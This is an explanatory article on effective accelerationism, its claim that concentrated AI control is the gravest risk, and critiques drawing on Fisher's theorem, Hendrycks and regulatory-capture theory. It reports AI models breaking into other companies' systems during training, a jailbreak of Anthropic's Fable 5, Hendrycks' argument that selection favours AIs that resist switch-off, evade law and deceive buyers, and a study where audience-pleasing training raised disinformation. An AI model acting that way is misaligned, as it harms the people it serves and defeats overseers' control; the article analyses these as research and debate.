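# Centralized control as the real AI danger: the effective accelerationist argument, its critics and the evidence

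## Effective accelerationism and the dispute over who controls AI

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that started on Twitter in 2022. Its followers want people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as they can, guided by markets rather than governments. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Much of what they publish is joking in form, but they are also making a serious political claim.

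Effective accelerationists argue that the gravest danger from AI is that a few companies, together with the state, end up controlling it while everyone else lives on their terms. They say safety regulation would bring that about, because the largest companies can best afford to comply with it and would help to write it. In their view, wide access protects people, through open source models, many competing developers, and no single point that someone could seize. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who is the movement's best-known founder, warned of "some sort of government backed AI cartel" and asked for "separation of AI and state" in a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

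Few of Verdon's critics would defend a cartel. They mostly disagree with him about whether safety rules concentrate control, and whether concentrated control is worse than the accidents and attacks that lawmakers write those rules to prevent.

### How e/acc began

Verdon earned a doctorate in quantum machine learning and worked on quantum computing at Google before he founded Extropic, a company that designs chips for AI. He opened an anonymous account, @BasedBeffJezos, a pun on Jeff Bezos, to try out ideas without having to answer for them under his own name. He has said that people in tech had grown so gloomy about the future around the start of 2022 that he felt some duty to "engineer a movement of viral optimism".

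In May 2022 four pseudonymous authors, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter introducing effective accelerationism (e/acc). Who wrote what is not entirely clear. Verdon told Fridman that he wrote the manifesto with Bayeslord, while Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, credits an "original post by Swarthy". The announcement on Twitter got a mixed reception. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes several users asking what e/acc was, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a frequent critic of the industry, calling the people behind it "absolutely bonkers". Verdon has admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost".

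The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) combines effective altruism and accelerationism. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the top priorities. Accelerationism goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism as a force that remakes society as it intensifies. E/acc's founders kept accelerationism's enthusiasm for speed, added an argument from thermodynamics that the universe favours growth, and meant "effective" as a jab at the altruists.

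Investors made effective accelerationism famous. By September 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator had added "e/acc" to their profiles, The Irish Times (2023) reported. In October Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which ends with a list of enemies. He also named @BasedBeffJezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. A month later OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" during the crisis, which Fortune (2023) took as confirmation that he saw the affair as accelerationists against doomers.

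Forbes named Verdon as the person behind the account that December. He told Fridman that the reporters had compared recordings of his talks with the account's voice in live audio chats, and had gone through company filings and his private Facebook page. Forbes defended the story as a matter of public interest. Verdon answered that an anonymous account helps keep the powerful in check, and that people who wanted to silence him would now know how to put pressure on him.

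The movement had no obvious party. In an informal Twitter poll, its followers split about evenly between left and right, according to The New Atlantis. The movement also outlasted its first burst of publicity. Three years after the launch, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) were still discussing its roots in thermodynamics in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*.

### Why its quarrel is with AI safety

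AI safety is the study of how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. One of its central worries is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In training, software adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until its answers score well, but the model may learn something different from what the developers had in mind. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news agency report on American AI policy, describes a recent incident of this worrying kind, in which OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training. Safety researchers fear similar behaviour from systems capable enough to resist correction.

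Misuse is the simpler worry. The model does what the user asks, but the user wants to cause harm, for example by breaking into a hospital's network or making a pathogen. Both worries grow as models become more capable, so most of the argument is about frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguishes people concerned with far-future risks from people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfake video are already doing. E/acc's founders direct most of their scorn at those who fear catastrophe, because that fear led to proposals to slow AI down or restrict who may build it.

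The bluntest proposal came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Over a thousand people signed at the outset, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. In May, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did sign a much shorter statement from the Center for AI Safety about the "risk of extinction from AI", which did not ask anyone to stop.

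Licensing is a milder restriction than a pause, but it lasts longer. A company would need permission from a government agency before it built or released a powerful model, roughly as a drug maker needs approval for a drug. Altman suggested such an agency to a Senate committee in May 2023. To accelerationists, the head of the market leader seemed to be asking the state to decide who could enter his market. Verdon told Fridman that his community wanted to call out proposals from the leading companies that might contribute to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it governs.

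Any such agency has to decide which models it covers. The usual measure is compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of that year, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them, running without a break, would need about four months.

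A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not affect developers working at the scale Verdon started at, at least until that much compute becomes cheap. After he quit his job, he moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought, as he put it, "about 100K of GPUs", the chips that do most AI work. Even a hundred H100s, far more than that money would buy, would take about 32 years to reach the threshold.

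Verdon did not reject everything that safety researchers wanted. Fridman read him four recommendations from a paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others:

- independent auditors should get access to AI laboratories;
- companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research money on safety;
- companies should have to adopt safety measures once they find dangerous capabilities in a model;
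- companies should be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

Verdon called the fixed share of spending arbitrary. He expected auditing firms to appear on their own because customers would want proof that a product was reliable, and he had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He objected to the government and the biggest companies drawing too close together. Bayeslord similarly wrote, in a post that The New Atlantis quotes, "we think reliability engineering is valuable work". This evidence suggests the founders accept that someone has to make AI reliable but do not want a regulator to define reliability.

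### Open and closed models

A trained model's weights are stored in files, and whoever holds the files can run the model. Xinhua's report defines open weights as the developer publishing those files for anyone to download, run on their own machines and fine-tune. The developer need not publish the training data, the full code or the training process. Strictly speaking, "open source" covers those too, though people in this debate use the two terms loosely.

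The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and people around the world made copies that nobody can now recall. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a government that wants to limit the risk has to find some other chokepoint.

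With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or a paid connection. The company can therefore switch it off, and a government with power over the company can force it to. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two models with strong hacking abilities: Mythos 5, open only to selected users, and Fable 5, a locked-down version for everyone else. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that Washington made the company disable both three days after launch. The reason was a disputed jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the action disproportionate but complied. According to Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, officials had used an export control directive, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

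People on both sides can use this story. Someone worried about catastrophe would be glad that a dangerous model can be shut off. An accelerationist would ask who gets to shut one off next time, and for what reason.

### The dispute year by year

- **May 2022:** The four founders publish the e/acc newsletter.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and a niche argument about AI risk becomes a public one.
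- **March to May 2023:** The pause letter, the statement on extinction and Altman's Senate testimony follow one another within about ten weeks.
- **October 2023:** Andreessen publishes his manifesto. Two weeks later Biden signs the order with the 10²⁶ reporting threshold.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires and reinstates Altman. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes "d/acc" in an essay.
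- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with a compute threshold a tenth of Biden's.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.
- **January 2025:** Donald Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's order.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety plans.
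- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported. The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes the same month.
- **August 2026:** The White House shows companies its testing framework. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that open models would not have to go through it. Xinhua added that the exemption covers American models, and could lapse for one that makes a leap in capability.
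- **October 2026:** The framework is still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

### Who is arguing

The AI debate has more than two sides, though many people in 2023 pictured only two. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices. The alliances among them can be odd. For example, Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill.

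Effective accelerationists want AI to be developed quickly and distributed widely, and they see an alliance between the state and incumbent companies as the main threat. Supporters of Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, also dislike central control, but they accept that AI carries serious risks, so they want to speed up the technologies that favour defence and decentralization. Anti-monopoly critics distrust the same few companies as the effective accelerationists do, and want governments to break their dominance.

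Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want rules, testing or limits on it. They disagree about which of these to adopt, and many also fear concentrated power.

Supporters of national AI dominance care most that the United States stays ahead of China. After the 2024 election, a number of accelerationists moved towards them, with results that 404 Media portrays as self-inflicted damage. A year earlier, Verdon had responded to one version of their argument, that foreign rivalry is a reason to close off AI. He told Fridman that "the strength of America is its variance", and that giving up that variance would mean giving up the country's main advantage.

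## The argument that concentrated control is the greatest danger

Verdon uses the word "variance" for far more than American openness. He means differences between companies, ideas, cultures, currencies and AI models, and he thinks a society that loses them loses its ability to adapt. His fear of an AI cartel grows out of that belief. He set out the general theory in notes he published as Beff in July 2022, and applied it to AI companies and governments on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023. He never wrote it down as premises and a conclusion, but it comes to roughly this:

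1. A civilization adapts through variety and competition, so whatever suppresses variety weakens it in the long run.
2. A central controller cannot steer a complex society well, because it sees too little and its models are too crude.
3. When a few people control many parts of a system, anyone who corrupts those few has the whole system.
4. People with too much power have done horrible things many times, while the fear of rogue machines comes from science fiction.
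5. Therefore the worst outcome is the AI cartel he warned of, and the way to avoid it is to separate AI from the state and spread AI widely.

Someone could accept this argument and still want a regulator, because it doesn't explain how AI would become safe. Verdon answers that markets will make it safe, because customers will buy AI that does what they want and unreliable AI will disappear.

### Variety and Fisher's theorem

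Verdon's main mathematical support is a theorem that the British statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In Verdon's version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness means how fast a type multiplies, and variance measures how much the types differ.

The reasoning is short. Suppose type *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the population and grows at rate wᵢ. Its share rises if it grows faster than the average, w̄, and falls if it grows more slowly:

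dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)

The average is w̄ = Σ pᵢwᵢ. If each type's own growth rate stays fixed, the average can change only because the shares change, so:

dw̄/dt = Σ wᵢpᵢ(wᵢ − w̄) = Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)²

The last expression is the variance. Fisher's result covers only the change that natural selection causes and leaves out other influences, such as a worsening environment, but it still gives Verdon's argument some support. If every type multiplies at the same rate, the variance is zero and selection cannot improve anything. A government that allowed only one design of AI would be in roughly that position.

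But selection uses up the variety it depends on. Suppose one kind of AI system doubles its copies once a month, another doubles them twice a month, and the faster kind starts with 1% of all copies. It will have half after about seven months and 99% after about thirteen. By then the average growth rate will have nearly doubled, as Fisher's equation predicts, but almost no variety will be left.

The OpenAI researcher known as roon objected in July 2026 that one fast replicator can take everything, so physics does not guarantee variety. Roon is right about the theorem, and Verdon's thermodynamics does not guarantee variety either. Verdon holds that matter is far more likely to end up in arrangements that capture more free energy, the energy available to do work. A single system that captured all the sunlight would fit that description as well as a thousand competing systems would.

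Living things do stay varied, because mutations create new types, habitats differ, and parasites tend to catch up with whatever is most common. Verdon made a similar argument in June 2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him for a documentary and a podcast episode, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He said that conditions keep changing, so variety is a hedge for a population. That seems fair, but it makes variety depend on circumstances, and some of AI's circumstances favor variety while others don't. Customers with different needs will want different models, but a company can copy its best model perfectly and replace every older copy overnight, which no organism can do.

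Hsu also put the safety advocates' reply to Verdon, suggesting that they would take as much variance as they could get, provided the chance of a very bad outcome for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied on Manifold that nobody can make that trade, because the rare extreme events include the great breakthroughs. He compared cautious people to those who keep their money out of the stock market and never grow richer.

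He has a point about breakthroughs, but the comparison leaves out the risk of ruin. If an investor has a 90% chance of doubling their money each round and a 10% chance of losing everything, the average outcome after ten rounds is about 357 times the original stake, but there is a 65% chance of having nothing. Whether more variance is good depends on whether some of the bad outcomes are irreversible, and Fisher's theorem has no bearing on that.

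Fitness also differs from value to people, since a flu virus can be extremely fit. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, cites the same theorem as a reason to expect many different, fast-adapting AIs, a prospect he finds frightening.

### What a central controller can see

Verdon's case against central planning adapts an argument from the 1940s, when the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Verdon restates it in terms of control engineering. He argues that officials see only part of what is happening, and that the information gets worse as it moves up the hierarchy. They then plan with "low-order" models, which roughly means they fit a straight line or simple curve to something much more complicated.

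Chaos makes this worse because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the error doubles every month, a 1% error passes 100% in seven months. Verdon adds that even total surveillance would not help, since officials would still have to compress what they saw into models a human can understand.

Verdon thinks a very clever AI would do no better. He asked Fridman to imagine a company in which 10,000 people all report directly to the chief executive, and doubted that even an AI in that job could take in all the information and steer everyone. Organizations that work have layers. An engineer looks at the code every day, a manager checks on five engineers every week, and people further up see more but see it less often.

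This is a good argument against a government office that picks the best AI designs. It is much weaker against a rule that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities or to pay for the damage they cause, because enforcing such a rule doesn't require a model of the whole economy. Verdon told Manifold that he used to want pure decentralization but now thinks "a balance is important", with a few simple controls at the top, though he opposes any AI regulation for now.

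His premise that central controllers are clumsy fits awkwardly with his conclusion that central control is the greatest danger. In the nightmare he described to Hsu, the controller is competent. A world government absorbs the leading laboratories, convinces people that they are too irresponsible to have AI, and runs a single system that understands the public well enough to "engineer consent for anything".

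A central controller could probably keep power even if it knew too little to run an economy well. Ruling people takes less skill, and Soviet planners misallocated resources for decades without losing power. In that case, a central controller's limited knowledge implies only that an AI cartel would govern badly. Verdon needs other premises to show that it would be a catastrophe.

### Corrupting the top

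The argument depends more on the premise about corruption. Verdon took it from quantum computing, where heat and stray radiation constantly disturb the machine's basic units, called qubits. Engineers spread each piece of information across many qubits so that no single fault can destroy it. People are unreliable too, he told Fridman: "They can get corrupted, they can get bought out." If a few people control everything, anyone who corrupts or buys them gains control of everything.

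The simplest version of the trick is to store three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. With a 10% error rate per copy, the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

A majority vote among three copies, each with a 60% error rate, fails about 65% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. In a discussion of hardware, Verdon explained to Fridman that if components are not good enough, adding more of them adds more errors than it removes. He did not apply this threshold to politics or mention that the copies' errors need to be independent. A thousand companies that build on the same base model share its flaws and may all fail at once.

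Verdon cited OpenAI as an example of corruptible leadership because, as he saw it, a couple of board members could have brought down the whole organization. Constitutions divide power between courts, parliaments and presidents because of the same concern about concentrated control. Many safety advocates would agree with his wider point, and some of them study how a small group could use AI to seize power. In 2026 he added that a powerful office attracts people who want power. He told Manifold that he believes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a good person, but that someone less honest could take over the company and its models.

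The healthy parts of a quantum computer can outvote a faulty one, but this protection does not carry over to AI, where one dangerous system might do harm that the others cannot undo. Suppose each of 1,000 developers independently has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 63%. With a single developer it is 0.1%, but everyone is at that developer's mercy. Spreading AI out protects against capture but increases the number of places where an accident or an attack can start.

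Verdon replies that good AI will strengthen whatever bad AI attacks. That may be so, but it depends on whether defence can keep up with offence, which error correction cannot settle.

He also told Fridman that safety is "just the perfect cover for centralization of power", because there is always another decimal place of safety to gain. A regulator that had made AI 99.99% safe could ask for full surveillance to reach 99.999%. The worry is reasonable, especially since some people in AI safety have discussed global monitoring. But regulators in other fields do stop short of that. Aviation authorities have made flying extremely safe without watching everybody all the time, largely because airlines and passengers push back when the rules become too burdensome.

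### Why likely tyranny does not make misalignment unlikely

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that concentration of AI "in the hands of the very few" was one of the biggest existential risks, especially if companies that control the flow of information joined up with the government. He said there was a "data-driven prior" for this risk, meaning an estimate of its probability based on past evidence, whereas people's priors for rogue AI came from the Terminator films.

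He is right that history has many tyrants and no machine takeovers. But people have never lived alongside machines more capable than themselves, so history has no examples of that going well or badly. The absence of takeovers is therefore weak evidence that one won't happen, just as the fact that no single bomb had destroyed a city by 1940 was weak evidence that none ever would.

The probability of AI tyranny does not determine the probability of losing control of AI. Someone can put the first at 20% and the second at either 5% or 40%. The two could also happen together, if a government seized power with the help of AI systems that it turned out not to control. Fridman suggested something close to this when he asked whether an AI could become the dictator. Verdon answered that a single central intelligence has never been the best way to control a system. But as with the clumsy planners, being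 inefficient would not stop it from being in charge.

Even if tyranny is the more likely danger, judging a rule also requires knowing how much it would change each risk, and Verdon gives no estimate of that. Suppose the chance of tyranny is 20% and the chance of losing control is 5%. A testing rule that raised the first to 21% and cut the second to 2% would still look worthwhile to most people. The same rule would look terrible if it raised the chance of tyranny to 30%.

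Verdon also asks his opponents to name each step on the way to doom and give its probability, and says he usually finds a step that is physically impossible or very unlikely. The exercise is useful because a story with five steps, each with an even chance, has only about a 3% chance of coming true. But if there are ten such stories and they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is about 27%. His own scenario also has several steps, since a world government would have to form, take over the laboratories, ban everyone else's AI and keep all of this in place.

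He also does not apply the same doubt to his own prediction. He refuses to give a probability of doom, arguing that the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate one, yet he says that centralized tyranny is much more likely than doom.

By June 2026 he had changed his explanation of the machine risk more than his ranking of the dangers. He told Manifold that current AIs have little or no interest in preserving themselves, since they start up, read their notes, do a bit of work and shut down, though he said this could change. His main complaint was now "hyperstition", his word for beliefs that make themselves come true. He argued that people who obsess over dangerous AI will build it, and he blamed Anthropic's trouble with Fable and Mythos on the company's decision to train a model for hacking.

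This is a large concession. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have already carried out break-ins during training, so the milder cases are no longer science fiction. And if laboratories can create dangerous AI by dwelling on it, then the danger is real and somebody has to restrain the laboratories, which Verdon would leave to the market.

### Whether markets align AI

Verdon's mechanism has two parts, liability and selection. He wants anyone who deploys an AI system to be liable for it, which should discourage businesses from buying systems that might get them sued. On selection, he suggested to Fridman that a neural network is "alive" while someone is paying to run it, and that people pay for the ones with "high utility to us". He said humans bred wolves into dogs in much the same way and can expect AIs to become just as friendly.

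Dan Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, starts from the same picture and reaches the opposite conclusion. Natural selection does not need genes, Hendrycks argues. It needs individuals that vary, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. So the question is which traits spread, and he expects many of them to be bad for people:

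- An AI that seems useful will sell as well as one that is useful, wherever the customer cannot tell the difference.
- An AI that a company cannot easily switch off will outlast one that it can.
- An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", and will tend to make more money.

He calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help an AI spread at people's expense, with or without malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which gives a shorter version of the argument, even counts it as selfish when an AI helps people build a successor that is cleverer but harder for humans to understand.

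When Fridman raised this, Verdon said that humans working with AI are a powerful combination and that he was not sure AI alone would win out. Hendrycks had already considered this point. He grants that variety helps a group decide well, but says a jury of adults does not improve when toddlers join it. He argues that if AIs become better than people at everything, companies that keep humans in the loop will lose to companies that do not.

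Verdon and Hendrycks disagree about who does the selecting. Dog breeders could see whether a puppy bit people, and they decided which dogs had litters. Verdon assumes that customers will keep that role with AI. Hendrycks thinks they will gradually give it up as they stop checking work that is usually fine and hand over bigger, vaguer jobs.

El and Zou (2025) tested a small part of this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two fairly small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model, simulating an audience of 20 people, chose between competing messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. The results below come from a version in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The figures show the percentage of messages that another AI model, GPT-4o, flagged as having problems.

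| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Results worsened in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The training made the messages more persuasive. When El and Zou showed human readers pairs of product descriptions, the readers preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases.

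This is decent evidence that pleasing customers is not enough to make an AI honest. It is not a full test of Verdon's mechanism, because the simulated shoppers never received the product, asked for a refund or sued. In a real market, some buyers would demand refunds or sue, which would punish the worst liars.

Liability has its own limits, though. It works through courts, so Verdon is still relying on the state here. It also deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. A company with ten billion dollars that might cause a trillion dollars of damage has little financial reason to worry about the other 990 billion. Markets and lawsuits are therefore likely to work well for problems like chatbots that give wrong refunds, but poorly for the disasters that safety advocates care most about.

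Hendrycks's argument also has weaknesses. He writes that natural selection "may be" a dominant force in AI development, and much of his argument depends on whether it is. AI development differs from natural selection in that developers choose what to train and can discard a model they dislike. His remedies include regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation. He also notes that unprecedented global coordination could stop the selection altogether, but Verdon sees such coordination as a cartel.

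Neither of them trusts a benevolent monopoly. Hendrycks tells a story, which he calls "highly improbable", in which one laboratory invents human-level AI, its researchers "resist becoming corrupted with power", and everything turns out well.

### Monopolies without the state

Verdon's premises apply to private companies as well as governments. A company that alone controlled the best AI would suppress variety, know too little and be just as open to corruption. But separating AI from the state would prevent only one of the ways control could become concentrated.

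Fridman asked Verdon what would happen if one company made a big leap and pulled far ahead. Verdon doubted that it would happen. He expects progress to follow "one big exponential", with no sudden jump, and he pointed out that rivals kept appearing after OpenAI, including Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral.

Exponential growth does not rule out a monopoly, however. Verdon explained the growth by saying that success in AI adds value, which brings in more resources, which bring more success. If that is true of the whole field, it may well be true of a single firm, and a firm with a slightly higher growth rate than its rivals eventually ends up far ahead of them. He also worried about the hardware, where Nvidia dominates the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML supplies the machines TSMC needs. All three reached these positions mostly by being very good at what they do, in the kind of market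 he recommends.

By 2026 he seemed to think a private company was close to the danger point. He told Manifold that Anthropic was on the edge of creating a "singleton", a single AI that dominates all others, even though the market did not want one. He said the clash with Washington would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had also had models as strong as Mythos.

He now defines the danger more broadly, telling Hsu that "the greatest danger is actually a huge gap in capabilities", whether the leader is a company or a country. He argues that whoever is far enough ahead can predict everyone else and so control them. He therefore wants a "Second Amendment" for AI compute, modelled on the American right to bear arms, so that no central authority can ban private ownership of the chips. He said that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that the gap should be smaller than it is.

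This version of the argument is more consistent than the 2023 one, but it makes "separation of AI and state" harder to defend as a complete solution. When a private firm gets too far ahead, the usual remedy is for the state, through a competition authority, to block its mergers or break it up. Verdon would rather rely on open models that stay close behind the leaders, and on cheaper chips, which his own company is trying to build. If those fall too far behind, he has no other way to close the gap.

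## The charge that safety rules protect established AI companies

Effective accelerationists rarely ask a competition authority to restrain the leading AI companies, because they expect the companies to end up steering the authority. Economists made the same argument about airlines, truckers and oil refiners decades earlier, and those who now make it about AI take most of their vocabulary from two old articles.

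### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run for its benefit, rather than mainly to protect the public. The state can force people to do things, which no company can, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power: to get a subsidy, to keep out new competitors, to handicap substitute products, or to help fix prices.

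An industry usually gains more from a barrier to new competitors than from a subsidy. America limited oil imports at the time, which cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler estimated that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but it didn't ask for cash because new refineries would have opened and claimed a share. Some rules directly handicapped substitutes. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

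Industries can get rules that protect them because voters have little time to follow regulation. Travellers choose between planes and trains each time they buy a ticket, but they can't vote on every airline rule. Elected representatives decide those rules, and the airline industry watches them far more closely than passengers do.

Stigler overstated his case. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years later, lists five core weaknesses in his article and puts overclaiming first. Stigler tested whether farming, railway and highway interests predicted each state's truck weight limits. They accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though it is now commonly associated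 with him.

People who make this charge today leave out Stigler's finding that small firms tend to get more from regulators than their size would suggest, because they too have political influence. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. He thought this was typical of industries with many firms. Few companies build frontier models, so the pattern may not hold for them, but the White House's August 2026 plan to exempt American open models from testing looks a lot like it.

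### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by Bruce Yandle, explained how laws that enrich an industry at everyone else's expense pass even though they ought to be unpopular. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Some years earlier he had joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already understood it well, and that some companies feared he would succeed in removing costly rules.

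His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The two groups didn't need to work together. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also made the bootleggers money, and regulators were content because a blanket closing rule is easy to enforce.

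Yandle's theory explains why a law passes, but it doesn't address whether drinking is harmful. A Baptist can be right about alcohol even if bootleggers support the same law.

### Four routes from a safety rule to a moat

Critics of AI rules use the term "regulatory moat" for a barrier to new competitors that comes from the cost or terms of compliance. A safety rule could create one in at least four ways, which critics often fail to distinguish.

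Licences are the most direct way safety rules could protect established companies. When Altman proposed that a government agency license powerful models, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, objected that this would "concentrate power in the hands of a few", as Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* reported. The conditions of a licence can matter more than its price. If a developer has to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, nobody who publishes open weights can qualify, however rich they are.

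Fixed compliance costs can protect large companies more subtly. Say a yearly audit costs $2 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on the audit, while a startup with $4 million spends half. If the audit also keeps out a rival that would have taken $50 million of the large company's profit, that company comes out $48 million ahead. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, gives two examples from Sam Peltzman, who offers a milder version of Stigler's theory. Large drug makers can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 because compliance was so expensive. Peltzman accepts that rules like these may still do good on balance.

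Many of the accusers, like Verdon, would rather rely on liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar, wants product liability to restrain AI companies in place of an approval regime. It adds that Europe's strict liability rules start on December 9. Liability costs rise with the harm a product does, so a startup with few customers usually owes little. But a lawsuit that a large company could easily settle can bankrupt a startup, and lawmakers can shield companies from liability. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects to SB 813, a Californian bill that it says would let companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence in court. If the certificate were expensive, liability would work like any other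 fixed cost, and the companies that could afford the certificate would be buying protection from lawsuits.

Official warnings can discourage the use of competing models without any law. In July 2026 Sacks said that labelling Chinese open models as "tainted" by intellectual property theft would scare American developers away from them. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article. He cited Cursor, which makes coding tools, and the AI startup Thinking Machines, which had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. This route is the hardest to measure, because a developer who quietly picks another model leaves no record, and the hardest to object to on principle, because a warning may be true. Sacks's complaint depends on the theft allegations being unproven, as he says they are.

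### The accusation from 2023 to 2026

The charge developed within about five weeks in the spring of 2023. In early May, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) made public a leaked internal document by a Google engineer, whom Techdirt names as Luke Sernau. He warned that open source developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI. Someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March, and hobbyists were adapting it with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. He wrote that hobbyists were doing things with $100 that Google struggled to do with $10 million.

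Altman made his licensing proposal to the Senate less than two weeks later. Techdirt linked the two events, arguing that a company that can't keep competitors out by being better would want Congress to keep them out.

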